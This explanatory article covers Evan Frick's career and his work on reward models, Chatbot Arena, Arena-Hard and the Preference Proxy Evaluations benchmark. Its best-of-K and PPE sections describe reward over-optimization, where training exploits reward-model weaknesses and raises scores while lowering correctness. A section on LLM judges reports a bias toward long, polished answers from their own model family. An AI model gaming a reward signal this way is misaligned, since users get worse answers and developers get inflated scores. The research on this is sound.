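# Evan Frick: research on reward models and Chatbot Arena

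## Evan Frick's studies, jobs and collaborators

Evan Frick is a machine-learning researcher who studied at the University of California, Berkeley. His work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by its users' votes. Both raise the question of how well a program can predict which of two answers a person will prefer. He wrote all his main papers with others, and the same few Berkeley researchers, including the founders of Chatbot Arena and of the startup Nexusflow, repeatedly appear as co-authors.

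### From votes to scores

A language model's first round of training teaches it to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions the way people would like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it further to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use a reward model for this step because human raters could not read every answer produced during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a version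 in which the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm uses each answer's "advantage", its score relative to the group's average.

Developers have other sources of reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, can also grade single answers against a written rubric. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended requests, such as writing a condolence letter, where no automatic check exists.

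Raters supply choices, however, and training needs numbers. The classical bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one strength number and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two of them. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-unit lead gives 73% and a two-unit lead gives 88%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair of answers is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 if the model puts the chosen answer two units ahead and 2.13 if it puts the rejected answer two units ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward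 differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If half the raters want brevity and the other half want detail, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit neither half. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. Researchers use Bradley-Terry mainly because it yields a simple training objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that human values don't necessarily fit this structure.

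The Arena score applies the same idea one level up. The competitors are now whole language models, each vote is a match between two of them, and the site fits one strength number per model. It reports that number on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, which uses powers of 10 and a divisor of 400 where the formula above has powers of e. A model with a 100-point lead should win with probability

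1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64,

or about 64% of votes, leaving ties aside. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76%, and a 10-point lead to only 51.4%. Two models can thus sit several places apart on the leaderboard while users would barely notice a difference between them.

### Studies and jobs

Frick describes his education and jobs on his personal website. He studied at Berkeley from 2020 to 2024, earning a B.A. in computer science with a minor in data science and Highest Distinction in General Scholarship. His early jobs were in software engineering. In the summer of 2021 he interned at Chess.com, where, in his words, he "made buttons button, clicks click, and moves move". He spent the next summer at Microsoft, working on how to allocate servers securely in a build environment of 10,000 machines, and returned in the summer of 2023 to work on a system for tracking and analysing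 changes across a computing environment.

He held his first research post from January to May 2023, between the two Microsoft internships. He studied the robustness of vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, when applied to dermatology. That August he joined Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory, and turned to language models, starting part-time work on RLHF under Jiantao Jiao, a Berkeley professor.

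In November 2023, while still an undergraduate, Frick became a full-time machine-learning engineer at Nexusflow, a startup Jiao had co-founded. There he used RLHF to improve chat models and trained function-calling models, which issue structured commands to other software, for business customers. In April 2024 he also took a part-time research job at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, the home of Chatbot Arena, where he worked on the site and on ways to evaluate models. He started a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science the same year, with Jiao as his adviser.

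From that spring, Frick was training chat models in one job and helping to run a public contest between chat models in another. The two kinds of work support each other, because a vote that ranks two models is also a labelled example for training a reward model. His website lists five selected works from these years: the chat models Starling-7B and Athene-70B, the benchmark Arena-Hard, and two papers on prediction. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method (P2L) that predicts a ranking of language models for a single prompt.

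### Collaborators

Frick's connection to Nexusflow is through Jiao and Banghua Zhu, who founded it together. Both studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhu finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2024 and became an assistant professor at the University of Washington that September, according to Jiang in *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*. Zhu is the first-listed author of Starling and co-authored Athene, Arena-Hard and PPE. Besides advising Frick, Jiao co-authored Starling, Athene and PPE.

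On the Chatbot Arena side, Frick's collaborators include Ion Stoica, who directs the Sky Computing Lab and earlier co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. Stoica supervised the doctoral work of Wei-Lin Chiang, who researched computer systems before turning to chatbots. Anastasios Angelopoulos came from statistics. As a doctoral student of Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning at Berkeley, he worked on methods for making machine-learning models more reliable. Chiang co-authored every work on Frick's list except Athene. Stoica co-authored Arena-Hard, PPE and P2L, Angelopoulos co-authored PPE and P2L, and Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-authored Arena-Hard and PPE.

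Tianle Li and Connor Chen are Frick's most frequent co-authors. Li is first author on the Arena-Hard paper, second author on PPE, and a co-author of Athene and P2L. Chen is third author on PPE and second author on P2L.

PPE is the only one of the five works with all eight of these people on it, and the one Frick most clearly led. On his website, he uses asterisks, the usual sign of equal contribution, to mark three authors for Starling, three for Athene and six of the seven for P2L. The PPE entry has no asterisks and lists Frick first, which in this field customarily means he did the largest share of the work. Author lists give little other information about who had which idea or ran which experiment.

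### Chatbot Arena, from student project to company

Chatbot Arena began with a rivalry between universities. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chiang and fellow students built Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, by training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They wanted to prove that it was better than a similar chatbot from Stanford. This story comes from Quinn's *In The Arena*, a friendly profile written for Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. According to Quinn, the students first had ChatGPT choose the better of two answers, but concluded that this method lacked rigour. They then decided to compare a language model's choices with people's, and this work became the first version of the site.

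Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one before learning which models wrote them. The site logged 30,000 votes in a month, far more than the students had expected. They published the Chatbot Arena paper in March 2024, and many of them then returned to their own research. Frick started at the Sky Computing Lab in April 2024, when Chiang and Angelopoulos had decided to keep the project going and AI companies were beginning to test unreleased models on it. Angelopoulos recalls that traffic rose about tenfold after one such model from OpenAI appeared on the site.

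In September 2024 the two moved the site to its own web address and renamed it LMArena. They incorporated it in April 2025, with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman. Angelopoulos has said they formed a company because he expected the project would otherwise run short of money and staff and probably close. The company, which has called itself Arena since January 2026, lists the University of California among its early funders.

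In January 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion. Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million to more than $100 million between the two rounds, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Part of its business is selling an evaluation service, launched in the autumn of 2025, to companies that include the developers of the models on its public leaderboard, whereas the academic project that Frick joined had no such customers.

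Reward models, Frick's other subject, have since become part of the leaderboard. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new language model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. The company trains a reward model on millions of past votes. It then takes real prompts and answers from the live site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to score both answers to each prompt. It converts the difference between the two scores into a fractional vote, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and combines these votes with the human votes on other models using the usual ranking method.

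Arena tested AutoEval on language models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained on data up to the end of that month. The correlation between the predicted and live rankings exceeded 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval picked the stronger model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points. This is a demanding test because at a 10-point gap users favour the stronger model in only about 51 votes out of 100. These results concern average votes over many prompts and do not show that the reward model can predict individual votes nearly as accurately. Arena also reports that its text reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges, but the judges it names include GPT-5, which was almost a year old by then.

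### Present role

It is uncertain where Frick works now. A copy of his website from November 2025 still lists him as a master's student, a research engineer at Nexusflow and a contributor to Chatbot Arena, but the text was clearly written earlier. It lists P2L as a preprint, although the paper had by then appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The jobs marked as "present" may also have ended.

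The Nexusflow job is the most doubtful. In late June 2025, Jiao and Zhu announced that they had joined the chipmaker Nvidia. Zhu became a principal research scientist in its Nemotron group, which develops models for business AI agents. zhangxinyue (2025), in *Chinese AI Talent in Spotlight as Nvidia and Meta Escalate Talent War*, reported that Nvidia appeared to have quietly acquired Nexusflow and that the startup's chief technology officer, Jian Zhang, had also moved to Nvidia. Neither company has publicly confirmed a purchase, but with both founders and the technology chief at Nvidia, Nexusflow seems unlikely to carry on as it was. No one has publicly reported whether Frick went with them.

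The evidence linking him to Chatbot Arena is stronger but also old. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, shows him updating the software behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so he helped run the site as well as study it. The profile gives only relative dates such as "12 days ago". Arena's recent blog posts don't show whether he is still involved, because the company signs them "Arena Team" and names no individual staff.

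The latest dated record of his work is from 2025. The bibliography page *Evan Frick* lists four entries for that year (the P2L preprint and the conference versions of P2L, PPE and Arena-Hard) and none later. Public sources do not show whether he finished the master's degree or whether he was at Arena, Nvidia or elsewhere in 2026.

There is no known recorded talk, interview or solo essay by Frick on evaluation or alignment. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post by Frick, Li and colleagues on Arena's website, comes closest. It presents PPE to a wider audience and lists him first among nine contributors. The views in the post, like those in the papers, are the group's.

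## Starling, Athene and Arena-Hard: training chat models and testing them

In November 2023 Frick and four Berkeley colleagues released Starling-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They trained it with a method much like RLHF, except that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human raters. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is attractive mainly because human preference labels are expensive. Banghua Zhu, Frick and Tianhao Wu shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. Frick's website lists it as a spotlight paper.

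### Starling-7B and its AI-ranked data

The team first built Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's news report *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The answers came from GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 and smaller open models such as Llama 2 7B. *RED* (2024), a later paper that reused Nectar, adds that some came from existing datasets. GPT-4 then ranked the seven answers to each prompt. It tended to favour answers listed first or second, so the team devised a procedure to counteract this. Each set of seven answers forms 21 pairs, which gives about 3.8 million comparisons.

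Next came the reward model. The team took Llama 2 7B Chat, a chat model from Meta, removed the last layer, which chooses the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They fitted this model to whole rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer out of all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers with scores a, b and c, the probability of the order A, B, C is

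P(A, B, C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c).

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Training raises the probability of GPT-4's rankings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes ranked lists like Nectar's as a richer training signal than pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

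In the last stage, the team improved OpenChat 3.5, an existing chat model built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. OpenChat generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called advantage-induced policy alignment adjusted OpenChat. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse each choice was than expected, then uses a squared-error penalty to change the probability of that choice by a corresponding amount, rather than raising it without limit.

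Zhu, Frick and colleagues report scores from before and after this stage in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-part conversations out of ten, the model rose from 7.81 to 8.09. On AlpacaEval, which counts how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, it rose from 88.51% to 91.99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it slipped from 64.3% to 63.9%. Starling's MT-Bench score was the highest of any model at the time except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It was just above the 8.06 of Anthropic's Claude 2, although Claude 2 scored much higher on MMLU, at 78.5%. The team reported that RLAIF had mainly improved helpfulness and safety, while mathematics, coding and factual knowledge stayed level or declined slightly.

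GPT-4 supplied the training labels and scored the two tests on which Starling improved. The gains therefore show that the method can train a small model to give answers GPT-4 rates more highly, but not how much people would notice the improvement. The team acknowledged that human raters may have different preferences and suggested adding high-quality human data. They also expected the reward model to have picked up GPT-4's biases. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that it probably favours longer answers and certain formats.

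Other experiments suggest that AI labels are a workable but somewhat noisy substitute for human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that training on AI preferences worked about as well as training on human preferences for summarizing text and for helpful and harmless dialogue. In *Are You Sure?* (2024), Devine had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times. The rankings did not always match, and training only on the answers that GPT-4 ranked consistently gave better results on chat tests in six languages than training on all of them.

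Because OpenAI's models had written many of the answers in Nectar and ranked them all, the team released Starling on the condition that nobody use it to compete with OpenAI. With computing help from Nexusflow, they later trained a larger reward model, with 34 billion parameters, on the same data.

### Arena-Hard: 500 difficult prompts and an automatic judge

MT-Bench also had so few questions that it often could not tell two good models apart. Chatbot Arena could, but only after thousands of people had voted, which was too slow for a developer choosing between two versions of a model in training. In April 2024 LMSYS, the student-led group that then ran Chatbot Arena, proposed Arena-Hard as a substitute in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 prompts from the site, with an LLM judge in place of the voters. Software called BenchBuilder selects the prompts,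 so the team can replace them as they go stale or leak into training data. A paper on the work followed in June, with Frick as third author, and appeared at ICML in 2025.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 user prompts. They removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English, which left 75,000. Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar prompts into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

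- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

A group of greetings ("Yo, what up my brother") averaged 2.7 points, and a group of physics problems averaged 5.0. The team dropped prompts that scored below five and topics that averaged below three. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger and more expensive model, rescored the remaining prompts, and the team drew 500 prompts at random from the 500 or so best topics.

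This filtering greatly improved the test's agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Agreement was 84.2% for the filtered set, compared with 57.5% and 66.1% for two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from the 75,000. The team's check on the scoring was weaker because it compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels with a majority vote of three other language models, not with labels from people. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo's labels were 85.6% accurate on 200 prompts.

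The judge, normally GPT-4 Turbo, grades a model by comparing the model's answer to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the pair on a five-point scale from much worse to much better, and a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It sees every pair twice, with the order reversed, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position. This makes 1,000 judgments per model, which a Bradley-Terry fit turns into a win rate against the baseline. A model as good as GPT-4-0314 would score 50%.

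Li and colleagues also proposed ways to measure a benchmark's quality. To estimate how much each model's score depends on chance, they redraw the judgments at random 100 times and recalculate the score each time. The range covering 95% of the results is the model's confidence interval. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark with Chatbot Arena, pair by pair. If both separate the two models, the pair counts +1 when they put them in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. The pair counts 0 if at least one does not separate them. The agreement score is the average across pairs.

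The team compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models, which form 190 pairs.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |

MT-Bench put the models in nearly the right order, as its rank correlation shows, but could confidently separate only 43 of the 190 pairs of models. Arena-Hard separated 166, with confidence intervals a third as wide. It led AlpacaEval by much less, about four points in separability and eight in agreement.

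The team must have calculated the 89.1% over fewer pairs than the published definition implies. Under that definition, a pair of models that Arena-Hard cannot separate counts as 0, so the average over all pairs could not exceed 87.4%. Narrow confidence intervals show that a new draw of judgments would give a similar score, but they don't show that the score is right, because a judge that always overrates long answers will do so on every draw.

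### Athene-70B: a large gain from an undisclosed method

In July 2024 Nexusflow used Arena-Hard to present its own chat model, Athene-70B, on which Frick, Peter Jin and Tianle Li shared first authorship. Nexusflow made it by further training Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with RLHF. *Athene 70B Preview* gives the new model an Arena-Hard score of 77.8%, against 46.6% for Meta's. Treated as plain win rates in the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that the judge would prefer Athene to Meta's model about 80% of the time. Meta had already trained its model to chat, so the result suggested that developers' first round of training left room for a lot of improvement.

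Outsiders could download and run Athene but could not reproduce it, because Nexusflow did not disclose the preference data or the details of the reinforcement learning. The company named the base model and the general technique, and referred readers to a company blog post rather than a paper. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from better data, a better reward model or training prompts that resembled Arena-Hard's. Frick, Li and Zhu were authors of both the model and the benchmark, so they knew well what kinds of answers scored highly on the test.

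Nexusflow also released two reward models, Athene-RM-8B and Athene-RM-70B, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Little is public about how the company made them. It is not publicly known whether people or an AI supplied the preferences, or whether either model was used to train Athene-70B. Frick and colleagues later included both reward models in the PPE experiments.

Nexusflow built its next model, *Athene-V2-Chat-72B*, on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of Llama. Chinese developers now make the strongest open-weight models. In November 2024 Brahman, Miranda and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI, released the Tülu 3 models together with their training data, code and evaluation tools. According to the launch post, *Tülu 3*, the models beat the team's target, Meta's own chat versions of Llama 3.1, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Part of the training used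 reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, so it needed no reward model.

### Do LLM judges reward the wrong things?

All three projects relied on a language model's preferences between answers. Critics argue that LLM judges favor long answers, polished formatting and answers from their own family of models, so a developer can raise a score without improving the answers. Li and colleagues accepted that their judge might favor long answers and its own model family. Reversing the order of the answers addresses position bias but not these two biases.

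The team also tested other judges. Agreement with Chatbot Arena was 89.1% with GPT-4 Turbo, 84.8% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised agreement to 91.5%, and the team suggested using such panels to reduce bias. GPT-4 Turbo's high figure makes gross favouritism towards OpenAI's models unlikely, since they made up five of the 20 models and promoting all of them would have upset the order. Milder favouritism could still go unnoticed, particularly towards a model that human voters already ranked near the top.

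In October 2024 NVIDIA reported an Arena-Hard score of 85.0 for Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct, a model it had trained with RLHF. The model led Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but human voters on Chatbot Arena placed it ninth. It fell to 26th with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting on votes. The lower ranking from human voters suggests that the automatic judges overrated the model. The further drop with style control suggests that style also sways people, in which case a benchmark can agree closely with human votes and still reward presentation.

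Arena's AutoEval addresses only part of this problem. Its reward model is trained on the site's own votes, so the labels no longer come from a single language model, but the data still reflects voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers.

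## Preference Proxy Evaluations: testing reward models by the models they train

A reward model is only useful if the language model it trains turns out well. Finding that out takes a full training run followed by thousands of human votes, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every candidate. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and eight co-authors released in October 2024, replaces the training run with cheaper tests. The team also ran the full experiment once, with nine reward models, to see which tests predicted its outcome.

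The standard test at the time was RewardBench, a benchmark from earlier in 2024. Its paper, *RewardBench* (2025), describes prompts that each come with a better answer and a worse one containing a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. Frick and colleagues objected that benchmark builders often produce the bad answers artificially, for instance by altering a good answer. In training, a reward model scores whatever the language model writes, so the mistakes in those answers are different.

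### Votes and checkable answers

PPE's first dataset contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 language models. The team started with 50,000 votes spread evenly across the models, removed personal information and harmful conversations, and sampled from the rest. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, although over half are in English.

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of non-tied votes in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the user chose. Guessing would give 50%. Athene-RM-70B, the larger of Nexusflow's two reward models, reached 66.6%, the best result of any reward model in the paper. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, reached 67.7%. A baseline that favours the longer answer reached 59.8%, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model with 340 billion parameters. But when users had chosen the shorter answer, the baseline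 was right only 6% of the time, compared with 63% for Nemotron.

The second dataset has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Each prompt comes with 32 answers, 81,760 in all. All 32 come from the same model, one of four, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing a stronger model's style. The team generally dropped prompts that a model got right more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

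Pairwise accuracy works here too, on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Another measure is the area under the ROC curve. The team rescales the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, and the area is then the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Best-of-K curves and over-optimization

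Frick and colleagues use best-of-K curves to show what happens when a training algorithm searches for the highest score, which neither measure shows. For every K from 1 to 32, they draw K of the 32 answers at random, keep the one with the highest reward, and plot how often it is right. A larger draw is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

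Suppose there are only three answers, with rewards of 3 (wrong), 2 (right) and 1 (wrong). With K = 1, the chosen answer is right with probability 1/3. With K = 2, the right answer wins in only one of the three possible pairs, the one without the overrated answer, so the probability is still 1/3. With K = 3, the overrated answer always wins and the probability drops to 0. A perfect chooser would reach 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This is an example of over-optimization, because the average reward of the chosen answer rises from 2 to 2.67 to 3 while its probability of being right falls to 0 by K = 3.

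This happens with real reward models too. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from a Chinese open-model project, was tested on answers by Claude 3 Haiku. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its best score at any K was 56.5% correct, but its score at K = 32 was 46.2%. Frick and colleagues chose 32 partly because picking the best of 32 shifts a model's answers about as far from its usual ones as reinforcement learning does.

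### The experiment

To find out which measures matter, the team trained the same language model nine times, changing only the reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model scored highest became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn place in that model's ranking became the "rejected" one. The team used the same random draws for all nine reward models.

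They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs and generates no new answers along the way. For any answer, let g be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. DPO adjusts the model to reduce

−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g(chosen) − g(rejected)))) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry penalty with βg in place of a reward score. Both values of g start at 0, so the penalty starts at 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how far the model drifts from the original.

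The team put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, together with three unaltered Llama models for comparison. Over six days they collected 12,190 blind votes on matchups only among these 12 models. The table shows the Arena scores beside two of PPE's measures. The rank correlation compares each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models in the vote dataset with the voters' ranking.

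| Reward model used in training | Arena score (95% interval) | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released) | 1178 (1168–1187) | n/a | n/a |
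| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 0.86 |

The models trained with the top and bottom reward models scored 44 points apart. That corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−44/400)), or about 56%, a modest but real difference. Whether training helped also depended on the reward model. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, while the best came close to Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, at 1228. A reward model's size was a poor guide to its performance. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last, and InternLM2's 7B reward model beat the 20B version by 31 points.

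### What predicted the results

A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how well the model trained with it performed. Its ranking of the 20 language models as a whole had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the best rank correlation of the nine reward models but the lowest accuracy, and the model trained with it finished near the bottom. A reward model can misjudge many individual answers and still rank whole models correctly, because its errors average out over thousands of votes, but in DPO each misjudged pair is a wrong training example.

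Accuracy also predicted Arena score better when the team gave most weight to each reward model's worst prompt categories instead of averaging across all categories. The correlation then reached 0.80. The team suggests that a language model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. Among the five checkable benchmarks, MATH was the best single predictor. The best-of-K measures were weaker predictors, which the team attributes to DPO's use of fixed answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward came third despite its drop at K = 32.

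The team reports an overall correlation of 77% between PPE and the training results. For RewardBench, the correlation was negative. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron scored 94.1 and 92.0 on RewardBench (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*), but neither improved Llama. This may be partly because RewardBench had become too easy to separate the top models. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, a blog post by zhilin123 (2025), estimates that only about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct, so small differences between scores near that level may be due to chance.

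### How strong is the evidence?

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95 by the usual formula. The team also examined more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt category, and the highest of that many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. Many of the intervals in the table overlap, so the order within the top four or the bottom four could easily change with more votes.

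Much of the result depends on the two Athene reward models. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 across all nine rows of the table, but 0.28 without the Athene rows. Nexusflow made both Athene models, and Frick, Li, Jiao and Zhu worked on Athene as well as PPE. Voters did not know which reward model was used to train each model they judged, so they could not have favoured Athene on purpose. But if the Athene reward models' undisclosed training data resembled Chatbot Arena votes, they would have had an advantage both on PPE and in the experiment.

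Chatbot Arena also supplied most of the training prompts, the vote dataset and the final voters. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes helps predict success on Chatbot Arena. The relationship may be weaker for other users and tasks. When the team adjusted the final scores for length and formatting, the correlations fell slightly for the vote dataset and did not change for the checkable answers.

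Frick and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to nine reward models, and they caution that the results apply to one base model and one training method, DPO. They consider the use of DPO a particular limitation because online methods, in which the language model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, may suffer more from over-optimization and may require different qualities in a reward model. They also warn that PPE's data may leak into the training of future reward models, which they propose to address by collecting new votes and adding new checkable benchmarks.

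### RewardBench 2 and online training

Online training is still used, so it matters whether benchmark scores predict its results. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses an open reward model to score the language model's own new answers and rejects DPO for this step. The evidence since PPE is mostly discouraging. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe the link between existing benchmarks and trained models' performance as weak. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a test of three reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several answers. When used for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common online method, two of them soon made the language model worse. However, a larger reward model, rather than people, judged the final results.

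The most detailed evidence comes from *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They object that PPE takes its checkable prompts from benchmarks that developers also use to test finished language models, which makes contamination more likely. They also object that using votes turns subjective preferences into a training target.

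They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used PPO with each of 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had not yet had any preference training. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table shows four of the 17.

| Reward model | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
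|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, high-scoring | 62.9 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tülu, mediocre | 59.5 | 57.5 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on reversed preferences | 36.2 | 40.0 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.2 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very poor reward model ruined the language model, but once a reward model reached a fairly low benchmark score, higher scores brought no further gain. The Llama-based reward model scored highest of the four on every benchmark and picked the best answers, yet training with it barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its origins with the language model it trains, and they advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also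 did worse, though by less.

This suggests another reading of PPE's experiment. The language model was a Llama, and the three lowest-scoring reward models were built on Gemma, InternLM2 and Nemotron-4 rather than Llama. But InternLM2-7B-Reward came third, and nine cases are too few to separate the effect of a reward model's origins from that of its accuracy.

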